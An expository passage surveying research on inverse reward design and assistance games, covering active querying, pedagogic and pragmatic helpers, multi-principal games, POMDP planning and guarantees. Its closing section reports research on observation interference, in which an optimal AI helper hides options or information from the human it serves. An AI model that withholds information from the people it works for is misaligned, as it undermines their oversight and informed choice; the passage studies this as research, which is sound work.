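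Mindermann and colleagues tested this on choices among 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a 10 × 10 grid with 20 hot or cold objects to approach or avoid. They measured *regret*, the true reward lost compared with perfect planning, in 100 new environments. A single choice among all the proxies gave the best results at first, but small random questions did better after as few as five answers. Choosing questions for their information gain improved the results further.

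Active IRD can also learn complicated preferences by asking simple questions. In one test, the true reward included hundreds of interactions between features, but the simulated designer set weights only for individual features. The program could still learn the interactions because it used the designer's answers as evidence about behaviour. When it wrongly assumed that the true reward had no interactions, it became confident and did badly in new environments.

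A simulated designer gave all the answers, following the same Boltzmann rule, with the same $\beta$, that the program assumed. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that such methods would benefit from better ways of explaining the system's uncertainty to people. Asking more questions doesn't solve the lava problem either. If a feature never appears in the training environment, no option produces any of it, so the program can't learn its weight from Alice's answers.

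### A separate proxy for each environment

Using several training environments makes it more likely that important features appear somewhere, but it also makes the designer's job harder. A change that corrects the robot's behaviour in one room may spoil it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate proxy for each environment. The robot treats each one as independent evidence about a single true reward and multiplies the probabilities:

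$$P(w \mid \tilde w_{1:N}, \tilde M_{1:N}) \propto P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w, \tilde M_i)$$

The proxies' numbers may contradict each other, as long as the behaviour each proxy produces in its own environment scores well under a single true reward.

This experiment involved real people, unlike the others on IRD described here. Thirty participants set weights with sliders for five grid maps, and another sixty did so for a simulated robot arm with seven joints in a room with a table, a vase and a person. Across the two studies, writing a separate proxy for each environment took 51.4 per cent less time on average than writing one for all of them, and it led to 69.8 per cent less regret in new environments. In the grid study, the average rating for speed and ease of use was 5.49 for separate proxies and 2.35 for a single one.

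The new method may have done better only because it used Bayesian inference and the usual one did not. Ratner and colleagues therefore also applied the inference step to the single joint proxy. This reduced its regret, but separate proxies still did significantly better, so dividing the task also helped.

The advantage depended on how well the task could be divided. It was clearest when each grid map contained three or four of the five relevant terrains. When every map contained all five, the designer had to weigh them all at once, and the two methods performed about equally. The time saved was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

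In all these studies, the participants saw the path they were supposed to produce, so the studies tested whether they could express a known goal, not whether they knew what they wanted. The method makes rewards easier to write, but it does not protect against terrain that is missing from all the maps, because the robot planned for the mean reward function.

### Learning about new features after deployment

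*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) describes a robot that keeps asking its designer questions after it has left the training environment. The robot collects the environments it encounters into batches. For each batch, it selects a few questions, and the designer answers each one separately for every environment in the batch. The robot carries the resulting belief over to the next batch. Risk-averse planning is supposed to keep the robot safe until it has learned the value of a new feature.

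Liampas tested this method in simulations on a 12 × 12 grid, where a program that knew the true reward function gave all the answers. The method identified that function after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the size and number of the batches. Active IRD in a single environment came close after about 50 answers but never identified it completely. When each new batch introduced features absent from earlier ones, the batch method needed about 40 answers. Liampas also tried asking for one answer per batch to save effort, but the robot's belief did not settle on any reward function, because an option could be best in one environment and worst in another.

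These simulations also measured how much reward is lost through caution, which Lavaland left out. While the robot was still uncertain, the cautious planner's rewards varied less from one plausible reward function to another, but it earned much less true reward than a planner that maximized the average. Under two strict settings, it tended to stay near its starting point. Liampas calls this "blindness to success". The loss disappeared around when the robot became sure of the reward and no longer needed much caution. The best setting tested was a mild penalty that subtracted the variance of the possible rewards from their average.

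The experiments with IRD and these three extensions used small grids, one-step flight choices and a simulated arm. The arm moves in three dimensions, but its reward function has only four features, which measure its distance from the person's head, the person's torso, the vase and the table. In none of the experiments does IRD or an extension infer a reward function represented by a deep neural network. Mindermann and colleagues argue that this is possible in principle, and suggest making it manageable by having the candidate reward functions share all but the last layer of a network. IRD has therefore not been shown to work on anything like the building game, where a helper would also have to plan for thousands of block placements.

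### The designer's one move

The podcast AXRP discussed IRD as part of Hadfield-Menell's work on assistance games. IRD fits the definition of an assistance game, with the restriction that Alice's only move is to write the proxy. The robot then acts alone in a world she may not have foreseen. She can't correct it, unlike the player in the building game, who could break a block when the helper built a wall too high. Active IRD gives her more moves before the robot starts work, and the batch method lets her make more afterwards. A helper could also start with the belief from IRD and update it from a person's actions, since the proxy and the actions are both evidence about the same hidden weights.

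Better inference can get only so much out of a single message. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove under strong assumptions that a very capable agent that maximizes a fixed reward over outcomes is safe only if the reward contains an impractically large amount of information about the designer's preferences. The result covers agents that construct the reward from whatever the designer has communicated, so interpreting a short message more cleverly doesn't by itself avoid the problem. One remedy they suggest is to keep learning people's preferences while the agent is in use.

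IRD also assumes that Alice expects the robot to take her literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with everyday conversation, where someone who hears that "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. The listener compares the words with what the speaker could have said, much as IRD uses the normalizing term to compare Alice's proxy with the alternatives. But if Alice knows that the robot will interpret her reward function this way, she may write a different one, and a robot that still assumes she expects a literal reading could misunderstand her.

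## Players who teach and helpers who expect to be taught

A player who shares a game with a helper has a choice much like Alice's when she writes a reward function. The player can do what serves her goal most directly, or what makes the goal clearest to the helper. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small game about office supplies to prove that acting as if the helper were absent is not always her best choice.

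### Paperclips and staples

A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1. The helper initially considers all values of $\theta$ equally likely. The human moves once and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The helper then moves once and makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each player receives the total value of everything the two of them make.

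If the human acts as if she were alone, she makes two staples whenever $\theta$ is below 0.5 and two paperclips whenever it is above. A helper that expects this and sees two staples concludes that $\theta$ is somewhere between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. It makes 90 staples, which it expects to be worth 67.5, instead of 50 of each item, which would be worth 50. If it sees one of each, it concludes that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

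If $\theta = 0.49$, she likes staples very slightly better. Two staples earn $2 \times 0.51 = 1.02$, and the helper then adds 90 staples worth 45.9. One of each earns 1, but the helper then adds 50 of each, worth 50. She gains 4.1 points from the helper's move by giving up 0.02 on her own.

To find the range of $\theta$ for which this pays, compare the totals. Two staples lead to 92 staples altogether, worth $92(1-\theta)$. One of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51 whatever $\theta$ is. The mixture is better when

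$$51 > 92(1-\theta), \quad \text{that is,} \quad \theta > \tfrac{41}{92} \approx 0.446.$$

The same calculation for paperclips, $51 > 92\theta$, gives an upper limit of $51/92 \approx 0.554$. If she makes one of each throughout this range, the helper's responses are still best. The average $\theta$ is 0.5 when she makes one of each, so the helper should still make 50 of each. When she makes two staples, the average is about 0.22, so it should still make 90 staples. Neither player can gain by changing policy alone, so the pair of policies is an equilibrium.

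The gain from teaching is small here. Only 11 per cent of the possible values of $\theta$ fall in the range, and teaching raises the average total across all possible values from 69 to about 69.3. The theorem shows only that acting alone is a mistake in some games.

### Teaching a robot to find its way

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a task in which a human has more to teach. She steers a robot around a grid for half of the available time, and then the robot starts from a random cell and steers itself. The reward of each cell is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each centred on one point of the map. The robot knows the features and infers the weights with maximum-entropy IRL. A teaching human chooses the path $\tau$ that maximizes

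$$\phi(\tau)^\top \theta - \eta\, \lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2$$

The first part is the reward she collects on the way. The rest is a penalty that applies when her path's feature counts differ from $\phi_\theta$, the average counts the robot would expect from someone with her weights, and $\eta$ sets how much this matters to her. The penalty makes her path informative because the robot looks for weights that reproduce the counts it has observed. On a map with two areas of high reward, the instructive path visited both. An expert who ignored the robot went straight to the better area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map.

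Across 500 random sets of weights, the robot had less regret and estimated the reward more accurately when it learned from instructive paths than from expert ones, both with 3 features and with 10. The human was a program that knew which algorithm the robot used, so the experiment shows how much good teaching helps such a robot, but not whether people would teach this way.

In a further test, regret was lowest when the robot assumed an intermediate level of rationality, $\beta$. A robot that assumes $\beta$ near 0 treats the human's path as random and learns nothing from it. A robot that assumes a very large $\beta$ expects her to follow the best path exactly. Many different weights have the same best path, so she can't show the robot which weights are hers.

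### Do people teach?

In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) compared people doing a task with people showing it to someone else. Sixty people recruited online moved around a grid with three possible goals. The researchers told some to reach a given goal and others to show a partner where it was. Reaching the goal already reveals it, but the people showing it still tended to choose the more informative route. For the two goals where the route made a difference, they took that route on an average of 1.8 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for people told to reach the goal.

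In a second experiment, another sixty people crossed a grid of coloured tiles. Each of the three colours was either safe or lost the player two points, which gives eight possible reward functions. People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those demonstrating it walked across several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain white ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. These detours helped a standard IRL algorithm recover the rewards, even though it assumed that nobody was teaching.

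Ho and colleagues' participants believed they were teaching another person, but people also teach machines. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies in which people taught robots. In some of them, the robot followed a fixed script and learned nothing, but its gaze and apparent responsiveness still led people to exaggerate their actions and adjust their timing. People respond to visible signs of learning, which can be misleading, so a helper that learns without showing it may get less teaching than it could use.

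### Treating an action as a message

Researchers call a player *pedagogic* if she chooses actions to inform the helper, and a helper *pragmatic* if it interprets her actions on that assumption. A *literal* player acts only to achieve her goal, and a literal helper assumes that she does.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) models a human who teaches and a helper that expects to be taught. The human follows the Boltzmann rule, but the value of an action now includes its effect on the helper's belief, and so on what the helper will do next. That effect depends on how the helper interprets the action, which depends on how the human chooses. The method therefore has to find a policy for the human and an interpretation for the helper that are consistent with each other.

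In one episode in a simulated kitchen, the human wants soup, which contains no spinach, but the helper believes she wants salad. She waits for a turn. The pragmatic helper reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it switches to soup. A literal helper sees the same actions but fails to work out the recipe, because it assumes she acts as if the helper already knew the recipe.

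With four recipes and $\beta = 5$, the pragmatic pair cooked the right meal 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for a literal pair. When the human was very erratic, at $\beta = 1$, the rates were only 29 and 24 per cent. Each simulated human behaved as her helper expected, so the comparison shows how much a shared understanding helps once the players have one.

Agreeing on what the human's actions mean is a separate problem. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a human who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Matching the colours seems natural, but the reverse code works equally well if both players expect it. A helper that expects the wrong code will fetch the wrong object every time. Players can learn a code by playing repeatedly. However, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false,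 no efficient method can guarantee more than about 63 per cent of the best achievable reward in the long run.

### The inference ceiling

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac start from literal behaviour and build up to a pragmatic helper in four levels:

- H0 is a human who acts as if she were alone.
- R1 is a helper that assumes it is watching H0.
- H2 is a human who predicts how R1 would react to each of her actions and takes this into account.
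- R3 is a helper that assumes it is watching H2.

In one example game, a human and a helper build one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The human places the third block and the helper places the fourth. The low shape needs both new blocks beside the stack, while the tall shape needs one beside it and one on top. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

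Suppose the human wants the low shape, but the helper gives it a probability of only 0.25. She places her block beside the stack. R1 reasons that a player who wants the low shape always does this, while a player who wants the tall one does it half the time, because the order of her two options makes no difference to her. Starting from a belief $b$ in the low shape, Bayes' rule gives

$$b' = \frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b} = \frac{0.5}{1.25} = 0.4$$

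This 0.4 is the inference ceiling, because the calculation already assumes a perfectly rational player. R1 still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts the last block on top. If she places her own block on top instead, R1 infers that she wants the tall shape and puts its block beside the stack. The pair builds the tall shape either way, as it does whenever the initial belief in the low shape is below one third.

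R3 escapes this by imagining a human who is dealing with an R1 that sometimes errs. With the error rate set by $\beta = 1$, R1 answers a block beside the stack with another one beside it 40 per cent of the time. It answers a block on top with another one on top 12 per cent of the time. The human can then expect the following scores:

| The human wants | Places her block beside | Places her block on top |
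|---|---|---|
| the low shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| the tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

H2 therefore places her block beside the stack only if she wants the low shape. When R3 sees the block there, it becomes certain that she wants the low shape and completes it, even if it initially considered that shape very unlikely.

R3 reaches that certainty only if the player always picks the higher-scoring option. If she follows the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 5$, the same formulas raise R3's belief from 0.25 to only 0.86. With $\beta = 1$, they raise it to 0.40, and R3 builds the wrong shape too. The signal also depends on the imagined R1 making mistakes. If R1 never erred, both placements would be worth the same to a player with either goal, so R3 could learn nothing from her choice. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that as R1 becomes more reliable, the human's $\beta$ has to grow exponentially to keep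 the signal clear.

### Games that one action can settle

Exact planning in assistance games is usually intractable, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify a class of games, which they call *action-separable*, in which the four levels produce an optimal pair of policies. In these games, every goal has signalling actions that it shares with no other goal, and using them loses no reward compared with playing alongside a helper that already knows the goal. Their algorithm checks both conditions in time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and helper actions.

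These conditions are hard to meet. The office-supplies game meets neither, because signalling loses 0.02 points at $\theta = 0.49$ and three actions can't separate infinitely many values of $\theta$. Laidlaw and colleagues' building game has far more possible plans than a player has actions, so placing one block can't identify the plan. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for future work the case where an action only narrows down the possible goals.

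They also claim that R3 is *corrigible*. In AI safety, the word usually means that people can correct a system or shut it down. Here it means that the human can steer the helper to either shape with one action, whatever the helper believed beforehand. R1 fails this test partly because the game is almost over. One more equally strong piece of evidence from the human would raise its belief in the right shape from 0.40 to 0.57. In Minecraft, the human could also break a wrong block. The results for the block game are calculated beliefs, and no people took part.

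### When the player isn't teaching

R3 treats a block placed beside the stack as a deliberate signal. But a literal player who wants the tall shape puts her block there half the time without meaning anything by it. When she does, R3 confidently builds the wrong shape.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, by Milli and Dragan (2019), proves that this kind of mismatch is the worse one in any game with a shared reward. The proof takes three comparisons:

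- With a teaching player, the pragmatic helper does at least as well as the literal one, because it is the best response to her.
- With a literal helper, a teaching player does at least as well as a literal player, because teaching is meant to improve on literal play.
- With a literal player, the literal helper does at least as well as the pragmatic one, because it is the best response to her.

Putting these in order places a literal helper with a teaching player above a pragmatic helper with a literal player. The block game is a good illustration. Suppose a quarter of players want the low shape, the helper knows this, and nobody slips. The pairs then complete the right shape this often:

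| | Literal helper | Pragmatic helper |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching player | 75% | 100% |
| Literal player | 75% | 62.5% |

Milli and Dragan then tested both helpers on the paths that people had taken in Ho and colleagues' experiment with coloured tiles. Each helper had to guess which of the eight reward functions a person had in mind. As the proof predicts, the pragmatic helper did significantly worse with literal people than the literal helper did with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, even with people who were trying to teach, the pragmatic helper was slightly less accurate than the literal one, but not significantly.

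One reason is that not everyone who was asked to teach did so as the model predicts. The teaching model described only 70 per cent of those asked better than the literal model did. In simulations with this mixture of people, the pragmatic helper's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90 per cent, while the literal helper's hardly changed. The pragmatic helper would still have been ahead, so people must also depart from the model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan could not identify.

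A more realistic model of people, which mixed the teaching and literal models, predicted their actions much better but did not help the pragmatic helper infer their rewards. Milli and Dragan use a small example to explain how this can happen. Suppose some actions occur under only one goal, so seeing one of them reveals the goal. Predicting how often these actions occur improves a model's overall accuracy but makes no difference to inference. Inference depends on how the model treats the ambiguous actions, and a model that predicts better overall can be worse at those.

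Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic helper responds more strongly to what the human does, and so gives her more control over the outcome, whether or not its model of her is accurate. This is true in the block game, where a player who knows how R3 interprets her can get either shape. With an R1 that starts with a belief of 0.25, nothing she does will get her the low shape.

But the reply is about control, so it doesn't address Milli and Dragan's objection about accuracy. A player who doesn't know R3's code can't use the control it offers. In the block game, the pragmatic helper completes more of the right shapes overall only if more than a third of the players teach. If only one player in a hundred wants the low shape, about 98 per cent of them have to teach for the pragmatic helper to do better.

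The evidence against pragmatic helpers is also incomplete. Ho and colleagues' participants gave demonstrations without seeing how the learner interpreted them. In a shared game, a player who gets the wrong shape can notice why and place her block differently next time. Neither Milli and Dragan nor Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested whether people learn how a pragmatic helper interprets their actions in this way. Until someone tests this, the literal reading is the safer choice for a helper that works with strangers, especially since a literal helper still benefits when they teach. A pragmatic helper makes more sense for people who have had time to learn how it reacts.

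### Several humans, one helper

A human benefits from teaching a helper her reward because both are trying to maximize it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people at once and tries to maximize, for example, the sum of their rewards. Each person still cares only about her own reward, so she may gain by misleading the robot about what she wants.

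In one simulation, two people each demonstrate a path on a small grid, and the robot pools the two paths and runs maximum-entropy IRL on them. Fickinger and colleagues calculate one person's best path with the formula that produced the instructive paths above, changing only the feature counts she aims for. These are now twice her ideal counts minus the other person's, so that the two people's counts average to her ideal. If she wants the robot to spend 20 steps in some area and the other person spent none there, she has to spend 40. Her best path was honest when the other person wanted something similar, but not when he cared only about a feature that was worthless to her.

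Combining the demonstrations more cleverly won't fix this in general. Fickinger and colleagues apply Allan Gibbard's theorem from voting theory to the case where people care much less about the demonstrations themselves than about what the robot does later. If the robot follows a fixed rule and each person has a strategy that is best for her whatever the others do, the robot must either consider only two possible outcomes or let one person decide.

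People have less reason to lie when their demonstrations have real consequences. In another of their games, people take turns choosing among several options and receive the reward for each choice they make. The robot then counts each person's most frequent choice as her vote and carries out the winning option once. Suppose a person's favourite is worth just under 0.5 to her, and every other option is worth at least 0.1 less. To vote falsely, she has to choose an option she likes less in at least half of her turns. With more than ten turns, she loses more than 0.5 in reward, which is more than she could gain from the robot's single action. If the robot acts as often as the people do, lying can benefit her again.

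Honest votes don't guarantee a good result either. Suppose two people value option A at 0.51 and option B at 0.49, while a third values only B, at 1. A wins by two votes to one, although its total value is 1.02 and B's is 1.98. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a robot that carries out a person's choice only if she has not made it before, which gives her a reason to reveal her whole ranking. The best option can still be worth several times what the robot achieves, and the bound on this worst-case ratio grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of options.

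## Deciding what to do while the goal is uncertain

Even a player who teaches well leaves the helper with some uncertainty about the goal, and the helper still has to choose an action at every step. The foundation example in the first section compared acting with doing nothing. A helper can also wait, watch the player's next move and then decide.

Suppose the helper is 60 per cent sure a block belongs in the plan, and the player's next move will reveal whether it does. Under the building game's scoring, placing the block now is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average. A helper that waits will place the block only if it belongs, so it gains a point 60 per cent of the time and never loses one. At a discount factor of 0.95, waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 points.

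More generally, a helper with confidence $p$ expects $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ points from acting now and $\gamma p$ points from waiting. Acting is better when

$$2p - 1 > \gamma p, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{1}{2-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.95$, the threshold is 1/1.05, or about 0.95. A helper that is 90 per cent sure should still wait, because acting is worth 0.8 points and waiting is worth 0.855.

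The threshold is this high because the example assumes that the helper can't undo a mistake and that the next observation reveals the right answer. In the building game, breaking a wrong block earns back the lost point. If the helper can do this on its next turn, a mistake loses only 0.05 points. Placing the block at 60 per cent confidence is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.58 points, slightly more than waiting, and the threshold falls to 0.5. (This ignores what else the helper could have done with the repair turn.) Weaker evidence also lowers the value of waiting. If the player's next move indicates the right answer only 80 per cent of the time, and the helper must decide right after it, waiting is worth 0.38 points and the threshold is about 0.77.

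The helper can do other useful work while it waits. Suppose another block is part of every plan the player might have. If the helper places that block now and decides about the doubtful one next turn, it expects 1 + 0.57 = 1.57 points. In the opposite order, it expects 0.2 + 0.95 = 1.15.

### Turning the game into a planning problem

In a longer game, the helper has to compare many actions in this way, and each action may change what it learns later. A POMDP can represent this because the value of an action includes the value of the information it brings. How to turn an assistance game into a POMDP depends on whether the human's policy is fixed.

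If the human follows a fixed policy that depends only on the state and on $\theta$, a designer can treat her as part of the environment, as Fern and colleagues do. The problem is then an assistance POMDP, in which the hidden state is the pair $(s, \theta)$, the helper's observations are the human's actions, and the solution is the helper's best response to her. Shah, Freire and colleagues (2020), in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, compare such helpers with agents that learn a reward function and act on it in separate steps. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues summarize the result as showing that the helpers can satisfy human preferences better than those agents. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, credit Shah and colleagues with showing that teaching by the human and learning by the helper emerge from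 optimal play, without being set as goals in themselves.

The block example shows why such a helper learns only when learning is useful. Suppose it can ask the player a question and get the answer by its next turn. At 60 per cent confidence, it should accept a loss of up to 0.57 − 0.2 = 0.37 points to get the answer. At 96 per cent, it should place the block without asking, even if the only penalty for asking is the lost turn.

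If the human's policy is not fixed, the problem is to find the best pair of policies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn this into a POMDP by imagining a coordinator who sees everything that both players see but doesn't know $\theta$. At each step, the coordinator gives the helper an action and the human a rule with one action for every possible $\theta$. The human then takes the action that the rule lists for her own $\theta$. In a cooking game, the rule might be to add bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup.

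Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the coordinator's problem has $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states and that the coordinator can match the return of any pair of policies in the original game. The coordinator has the same information as the helper, so it has the same belief about $\theta$. Therefore, some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and that belief, and the helper doesn't need to remember past moves after using them to update its belief.

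Cooperative games with hidden information are generally much harder to solve than assistance games in which both players see the whole state. If each player keeps making private observations, each has to consider everything the other might have seen, and the known general methods take doubly exponential time. In these assistance games, the only hidden information is $\theta$, which never changes.

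### Shortening the list of moves

The coordinator still has many moves to choose from. Each move combines one of $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ rules for the human with one of the helper's $|A^R|$ actions. In a cooking game with two ingredients, each player can add either ingredient or do nothing, which makes three actions. The coordinator then has $3^2 \times 3 = 27$ moves with two recipes and 2,187 with six. In the building game, a single rule would be a list of about $10^{400}$ actions.

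Planning several steps ahead makes the problem harder, because a plan must specify what the helper will do after every action the human might take. If both players have three actions, the helper alone has $3^{13}$, or about 1.6 million, plans for three steps and more than $10^{19}$ for four. Planning algorithms can discard many of these early, but they still have to compare a large number.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid listing the human's rules. A Bellman update is the basic step of value iteration, which here calculates the values of plans backwards from the end of the game. Their method relies on the human having full information. She knows $\theta$, so if she also knows how the helper will respond to each of her actions, she can work out which is best for her.

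Let $\sigma$ be a plan in which the helper takes action $a^R$ now and follows the plan $v(a^H)$ after the human takes action $a^H$. Let $\alpha_\sigma(s)$ be the return from following $\sigma$ in state $s$, where $s$ now includes $\theta$. The modified update is

$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\, \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s').$$

The maximum selects the human's best action separately for each $\theta$. With six recipes and three actions, the algorithm compares 6 × 3 = 18 possibilities for the human instead of the $3^6 = 729$ rules in the standard update. The coordinator then chooses only among the helper's own actions. Malik and colleagues prove that this reduces the time and memory for each step of value iteration by a factor of $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ and that the policy is still optimal.

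They measured the difference in a cooking game where the players earn one point if they make the right meal and nothing otherwise. With two ingredients, the computing times were as follows:

| Recipes | Coordinator's moves | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 395 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | 729 | out of memory | 0.22 s |
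| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.31 s |

With three ingredients, the standard update had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

For larger games, Malik and colleagues built the same idea into two approximate planners. One calculates values only for a representative set of beliefs. After an hour on a game with five ingredients, the standard version had found only a policy worth 0. The modified version reached the maximum value of 0.9025 with five, six and seven ingredients. The other planner samples possible continuations of the game. With four ingredients and four recipes, after 30,000 samples, it averaged 0.63 with the modification and 0.43 without it, although results varied widely between runs. The largest game Malik and colleagues report solving had about $10^{10}$ states.

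The modification also allows for a human who makes mistakes. The algorithm can replace the maximum over her actions with an average, weighted by the Boltzmann rule or any other rule based on her Q-values.

Malik and colleagues also ran a small pilot study with twelve people, ten of whom had a technical background. Each person cooked with two helpers, one designed on the assumption that people would teach it and one without that assumption, and the researchers told them in advance which was which. The first helper did significantly better when there were five recipes, but the two did about equally well with two, three or four. Ten of the twelve people preferred the first helper. The study suggests that people can use such a helper once they know about its assumption, but it doesn't show how they would treat it without being told.

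The modified update removes the exponential growth in the number of rules, but the algorithm still goes through every $\theta$. It can therefore easily handle a game with six recipes, but the building game is far too large for it. Laidlaw and colleagues address this by combining tree search with learned predictions.

### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

Malik and colleagues' exact method computes an optimal pair of policies in advance, but it doesn't address how a human and a helper who start without a shared plan could come to follow one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study this problem in a game of $T$ short rounds. In each round, the human sees her current preference $\theta_t$ and acts, the helper sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Only what the players have learned carries over to the next round.

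Their guarantees use a version of assistance regret that compares the players with a fraction $\alpha$ of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same preferences:

$$\text{Regret}_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_R} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_R; \theta_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward the players receive in round $t$. The learning algorithms in the paper achieve low regret for $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 0.63. If the best pair would have averaged 0.8 points a round, the algorithms therefore guarantee a long-run average of at least about 0.51.

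The total regret grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound on the average regret per round therefore shrinks as $1/T^{1/4}$, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. The players can learn faster if they agree beforehand on a code that translates sequences of human actions into helper policies. The total then grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, and four times as many rounds are enough to halve the bound on the average. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can improve on this rate.

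These algorithms avoid searching through all pairs of policies, of which there are $10^{20}$ in a game with ten preferences and ten actions for each player. In this game, the helper's policy is a table with one response for each human action, and the human chooses the entry that best serves her current preference. Adding an entry to the table can't hurt her, but it helps less if the existing entries already serve most of her preferences. For problems with such diminishing returns, known algorithms can efficiently guarantee a fraction $1 - 1/e$ of the best possible value.

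An example shows why a better guarantee is out of reach. A helper can fetch one of many toolboxes, each suited to certain jobs. The human knows which job she has to do, but can only press one of three buttons, which do nothing except send a signal. The helper can respond with at most three different toolboxes, so the players should choose the three that together cover the most jobs.

This is the maximum coverage problem. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than a fraction $1 - 1/e$ (about 63 per cent) of the best coverage is NP-hard, so an efficient method for doing it would give efficient methods for a huge class of problems widely believed to have none. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that any efficient learning algorithm with a better factor would give efficient randomized methods for the same problems. The result concerns the worst case, so players can still do better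 than 63 per cent in many games.

The positive guarantee has a practical weakness: it requires the human to follow an algorithm too. Her algorithm repeatedly computes a good joint policy from her past preferences but rarely changes that policy, so the helper has time to adapt. The helper's algorithm, which is more realistic, keeps a separate record for each human action and learns which responses have earned the most reward recently.

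The guarantee also requires the sequence of preferences to be fixed in advance. If an opponent could choose each preference after studying the players' earlier moves, the players could keep falling further behind the best pair. In one game with three preferences and two human actions, they would fall at least $T/6$ points behind. Real people don't choose their preferences to thwart the helper, but what they want next may well depend on what it has just done. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open what happens in a long interaction with one fixed preference, which is the situation in the building game.

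### When the helper can hide information

These results assume that both players can see the whole state. In practice, each may see things that the other can't. The games then become as hard as general cooperative games with hidden information, because $\theta$ is no longer the only thing hidden. A helper that can control what the human sees also has to decide whether to do so.

A helper should often give the human more information. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a helper tries to install a piece of software and succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment that is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without further information, she doesn't run it, because it is worth −0.5 on average. The best helper therefore turns on the error log before installing, so that she can see whether the installation failed. She can then run the experiment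 only when the installation has worked, which is worth 0.5 on average.

The paper's central example gives the opposite result. A human wants to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips, and asks for a list of the available versions. Only some are compatible with the other software on the machine. The helper knows which ones but can't tell her, and can only remove versions from the list before she sees it. She then picks a version and earns one point if it works. If one of four versions is compatible, a random choice from the full list earns 0.25 points on average, while a choice from the shortened list earns 1, so the best helper hides the incompatible versions.

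Emmons and colleagues call this observation interference. An action interferes if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the human strictly more information. Here, more information means that someone with the fuller observation could produce the poorer one from it without knowing the state. For example, someone with the full list of versions could cross some out to get the shortened list, but someone with only the shortened list could not recover the full one.

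If the human knows the helper's policy, this does not contradict the classic result that extra information never worsens a single decision-maker's best achievable outcome. She knows that the helper removes exactly the incompatible versions, so she can work out from the shortened list which versions are compatible, which she could not do from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies without interference in this wider sense, which compares whole policies rather than single actions.

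If the helper can communicate freely with the human, it never has to hide anything to share what it knows. But messages take time to read and can be misunderstood, so Emmons and colleagues expect the problem even in helpers that can write to their users. In a model where a human chooses among products, hiding some of them lets the helper pass on what it knows but destroys information that only the human has. The more the helper knows that the human doesn't, the stronger its incentive to hide products.

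A helper may also hide information because the human makes mistakes. Suppose she must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The helper can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which setting is better. With the summary, she compares an expected value of 4 with 0. Under the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$, she chooses correctly 98 per cent of the time and earns 3.93 on average. With the manual, she chooses correctly almost every time when the better setting is worth 7, but only 73 per cent of the time when it is worth 1, and she earns 3.86 on average. The gain from hiding the values is small, and it depends on the assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake.

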